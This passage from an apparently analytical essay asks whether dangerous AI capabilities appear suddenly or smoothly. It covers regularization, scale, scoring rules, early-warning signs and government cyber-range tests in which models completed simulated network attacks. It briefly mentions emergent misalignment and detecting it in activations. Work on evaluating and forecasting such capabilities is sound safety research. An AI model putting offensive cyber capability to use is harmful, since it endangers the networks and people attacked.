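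How much developers have to extrapolate also depends on how far apart their tests are. Early safety frameworks spaced tests by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for one after every sixfold increase. Assessments published in 2026 cover particular models. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) assesses one model for misuse and loss of control, and includes testing by outside groups. Tying an assessment to a release does not by itself limit how much can change between tests, because a new model may use slightly more compute than the last one or far more.

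Spacing tests more closely helps most when a capability grows smoothly, because each result then helps predict the next. If the capability appears suddenly, closer spacing only shortens the delay before it is discovered.

### From regularization to scale

Many of the clearest jumps in earlier sections occur when researchers vary the regularization strength β. Developers usually increase model size, data and computing power, and seldom increase regularization. A jump found by varying β therefore matters for their forecasts of dangerous capabilities only if scaling can also take a model past the point where the jump occurs.

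The earlier example of two competing solutions, A (error 0.02, squared norm 50) and B (error 0.10, squared norm 10), shows how this could happen. Their losses are equal at β = 0.002. Suppose that a larger network can carry out A with a squared norm of only 30. The losses are then equal at β = 0.08/20 = 0.004. At a constant β of 0.003, the best small network uses B (loss 0.13, versus 0.17 for A) and the best large one uses A (loss 0.11, versus 0.13 for B). The mechanism therefore changes abruptly with size at the same β. In general, scaling causes a switch if it moves the point of equal loss past the β in use.

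More data can have the same effect. In the worked example from singular learning theory, the complex solution takes over at 4,170 examples without a penalty and at 9,120 with β = 0.0005, so a researcher can cross the boundary by changing either the data or the penalty. Extra computing power is less likely to change which solution is best, but it can let a slow network train long enough to reach it. Halving the weight decay roughly doubles the time to grok, so longer training can make up for weaker decay.

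To apply a result about β to network size, researchers would have to map the boundary between mechanisms as both vary on one task, identify the mechanisms on each side, and check that the change becomes sharper as networks grow. No published study appears to have done this for a language model.

Better evidence suggests that training data and model size can substitute for each other. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their 80 partly randomized copies of a half-billion-parameter model, they also varied the share of multiple-choice questions in the training data. At 5 per cent, most copies scored close to zero because they did not produce valid answers. At 10 per cent they split into two clusters, and above 20 per cent all 80 scored at least as well as guessing. A model three times as large consistently scored that well with only 10 per cent. Neither result involved regularization.

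A common scale for all these variables would make forecasting easier. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) proposes the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting its training text. According to the paper, abilities appear once this loss falls below a threshold. A sweep over β could test this, since an ability should disappear if stronger regularization raises the loss back above the same threshold.

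Some mechanisms in real language models appear quickly, at least over training. In one task from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Pythia models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. Across the paper's tasks, this kind of patching recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that a new mechanism caused the new ability.

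Size affected this ability more gradually. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the task, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. A mechanism can therefore appear abruptly in every training run even though the average time at which it appears shifts smoothly with scale.

### Mechanisms that change behind a steady score

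A network can switch to a new mechanism without gaining a new capability. For example, switching between the Clock and Pizza algorithms would not change its accuracy on modular addition.

Two mechanisms can also give the same answers on familiar inputs but different answers on new ones. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions. Every question in the training data fitted both the correct rule, which depends on grammatical structure, and a wrong rule based on word order. Other training sentences favoured one rule or the other. When 90 per cent of these sentences favoured the correct rule, most of 80 six-layer networks scored 100 per cent on new sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some scored zero. A test using questions like those in the training data would not have distinguished these networks.

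This counts against the premise that capability jumps along with mechanism, but the worry behind that premise mostly remains. A switch in mechanism that leaves every test score unchanged is harder to notice, and it may still matter when people use the model in ways the tests did not cover. Emergent misalignment is similar, since a narrow and a general solution can both fit the same harmful examples.

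### Sudden success from steady progress

A capability can also jump when no mechanism changes abruptly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p²⁰.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

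As success per step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, success on the whole task rises from 1 to 36 per cent. This can happen without any reorganization inside the model. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites earlier work that found the same multiplicative effect in capabilities composed of several smoothly improving skills.

Forecasting is much easier when each step is scored, because the logarithm of overall success is 20 times the logarithm of success per step. At 0.80 per step, ten attempts at the whole task would have only an 11 per cent chance of producing even one success. But even if each attempt ended at its first failed step, the ten would include about 49 individual steps, enough for a rough estimate of p.

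AISI's results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, look gradual or sudden depending on how they are scored. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22, an increase of a little over a third. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, so a count of finished attacks makes the ability look new.

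#### Scoring rules and their critics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring rules explain many reports of emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. A rule that gives credit only when a long answer is entirely correct behaves like the 20-step task. When they rescored the outputs of GPT-3 models with measures that give partial credit, the sharp rise became smooth.

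Zhao gives a general form of the argument. Let Z be a continuous score that measures how close a model comes to a correct answer, and let the benchmark count an answer as correct if Z exceeds a threshold τ. The reported accuracy is

A = P(Z > τ)

If Z follows a bell curve across questions, accuracy rises from 10 to 90 per cent while the average of Z rises by only 2.56 standard deviations. Z has a small standard deviation on a benchmark of very similar questions, so accuracy will rise more sharply there than on a varied benchmark, even if the model improves at the same rate on both.

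However, some sharp rises remain under continuous scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities*, accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score (which averages the squared errors of the predicted probabilities) all improved on two multiple-choice benchmarks only when the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. A single scoring rule can't easily explain why they changed together, though these changes occurred during training, not with scale.

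The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as emergent. Four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get a value of 8.5 (the total gain of 85 divided by the median step of 10), which is below the cutoff for emergence even though the step from 20 to 90 looks like a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where discontinuities remained under a different metric.

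The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found across random seeds are the strongest evidence that jumps are not just an artifact of the measure, because the clusters remained under continuous measures. Among models trained on only 5 per cent multiple-choice questions, clusters appeared in the continuous loss but not in accuracy. But the share of successful networks usually changed gradually with model size. Someone who trains one model at each size may therefore see a jump at a size that depends partly on chance. They would do better to forecast the probability that a model of a given size has the ability than the size at which the ability must appear.

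Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the published curves. If so, sudden capabilities are easier to predict but no less dangerous, because a successful cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the attacker could have completed some of its steps a year earlier.

### Many small jumps in a smooth average

Skills that a network acquires abruptly, one at a time, can add up to a smooth error curve, as in Zhao's model. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in language models by using gradients to sort a model's behaviour into skills. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the power law needed to explain how the error falls with scale.

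For example, a model might learn its most common skills first, need the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and fail whenever it lacks the skill it needs.

| Skills learned | Share of cases that fail | Improvement from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15 percentage points |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 percentage points |

Each time the model learns a skill, it goes from complete failure to complete success on that skill, but by the hundredth skill this barely changes the average error. A dangerous capability that ordinary text rarely calls for could be among these later skills. Even if the model acquired it abruptly, the change in average error would be too small to distinguish from noise.

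Researchers can find such jumps by splitting the average into parts. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who broke down a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that models retrained with different seeds formed a single smooth cluster on training loss but separate clusters on multiple-choice questions.

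The same caution applies to indexes that combine many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. In another analysis, it found that growth sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, which is a change in slope rather than a jump in level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* similarly found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. A steady index is good evidence that overall progress across many tasks has no large break, but performance on each task could still have changed abruptly at a different time.

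### A cyber range that models solved all at once

A cyber range is a simulated network on which researchers test hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

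*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The specialists' forecast was wrong, but a direct test revealed the error.

The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Unless the two models faced different conditions, none of this explains why one always failed and the other always succeeded.

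The result records only outcomes, so it is not evidence of a new mechanism. Even the change in ability may be smaller than it looks. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 22 per cent, and 11 successes out of 11 are compatible with a rate as low as 76 per cent (both limits at 95 per cent confidence). For a task with 20 equal steps, these rates correspond to success rates of 93 and 98.6 per cent per step. A moderate and possibly smooth improvement in reliability could therefore have produced a result that looks abrupt. Two data points also cannot distinguish a jump from a steep but smooth increase, and the models come from different generations, so they probably differ in many ways.

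Graded tests of the same pair show a large but partial improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that average success on its simulated attack scenarios rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On another set of tests using real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

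These results are compatible with Google's steady index, because the index averages over many abilities, while Zero Energy requires a single success at the end of a long task. Neither would have been enough to forecast the other, even if both had covered the same company's models.

### Warning signs before a transition

Physicists can often tell that a second-order transition is near, because the system recovers more slowly from disturbances and fluctuates more. The single-weight linear network shows where these signs come from. Let s be the size of the weight in each layer, η the correlation between input and correct output, and T the noise level. With one hidden layer and β above the threshold, the best solution is s = 0, where the loss has a curvature of 4(β − η). The variance of s around this point is the noise divided by the curvature:

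T / (4(β − η))

As β falls towards η, the curvature goes to zero and the fluctuations grow. They are ten times as large 0.01 above the threshold as 0.1 above it. Someone who measured them could estimate where the threshold lies before reaching it.

With two hidden layers, the transition is first-order and the curvature at zero is 6β. The variance is

T / (6β)

which does not depend on η at all. The fluctuations are therefore the same whether there is a strong pattern to learn or none, and they give no sign when β passes the tie and the learned solution becomes the better one. A network that sits at zero could remain there long afterwards and then change suddenly.

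In this model, there is more warning before an ability is lost than before one appears. The curvature around the learned solution falls to zero as that solution disappears, but the curvature around the zero solution stays positive at every β above zero. This is unfortunate for predicting dangerous capabilities, which requires warning before an ability appears, although real networks rarely start out having learned nothing.

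#### Looking for the solution early

Researchers can sometimes predict a first-order transition even without local warning signs, because the better solution often exists before ordinary training finds it. They can look for that solution directly by fine-tuning a small model on the task in question. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning on some tasks made the ability emerge at a smaller scale. The smaller models may have had enough capacity already but seen too few examples. Fine-tuning can therefore show what a later model might learn without it, if forecasters choose the right task to test.

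Another way is to train many networks and look for rare successes. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, two clusters appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most networks succeeded. The first successful seeds were therefore an early sign of what would become the usual outcome in larger networks.

If 5 per cent of runs succeed, a researcher needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Training 59 copies of a frontier model would cost too much, so nobody does it. Randomizing only the top layers and retraining, as Zhao and colleagues did, is much cheaper, but it can reveal only differences that arise during retraining, since every copy inherits the same lower layers.

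#### Internal measures that changed first

Several internal measures have changed before behaviour did. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that useful features built up gradually while a network still performed poorly, and then the network suddenly mastered the whole task. It trained on each example only once, so this was not a delayed shift from memorizing to generalizing, as in grokking. The trigonometric circuit that Nanda and colleagues studied also grew long before accuracy on unseen sums rose. In the sweep over bad medical advice, signs of misalignment appeared in the activations at a much lower share of bad data than in behavioural tests.

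These findings contradict the strongest form of the premise, that nothing measurable gives warning, but they support only a limited kind of forecast. Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the finished circuit before they could measure its growth. The attention patterns in the Pythia models pose the same problem, because the researchers took them from a copy that could already do the task. For algorithmic tasks, researchers can often work out in advance which intermediate results a solution will need, but nobody knows what to look for in this way for most dangerous capabilities.

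No published study appears to have used an internal measure to forecast the model size or amount of training data at which a language model would gain a new capability, and then trained the model to check. Such a study would have to record its forecast in advance and count false alarms as well as hits, since a feature may grow without a new capability following. It could start with the repetition task in Pythia, using models of up to 70 million parameters to forecast the success rate at 160 million.
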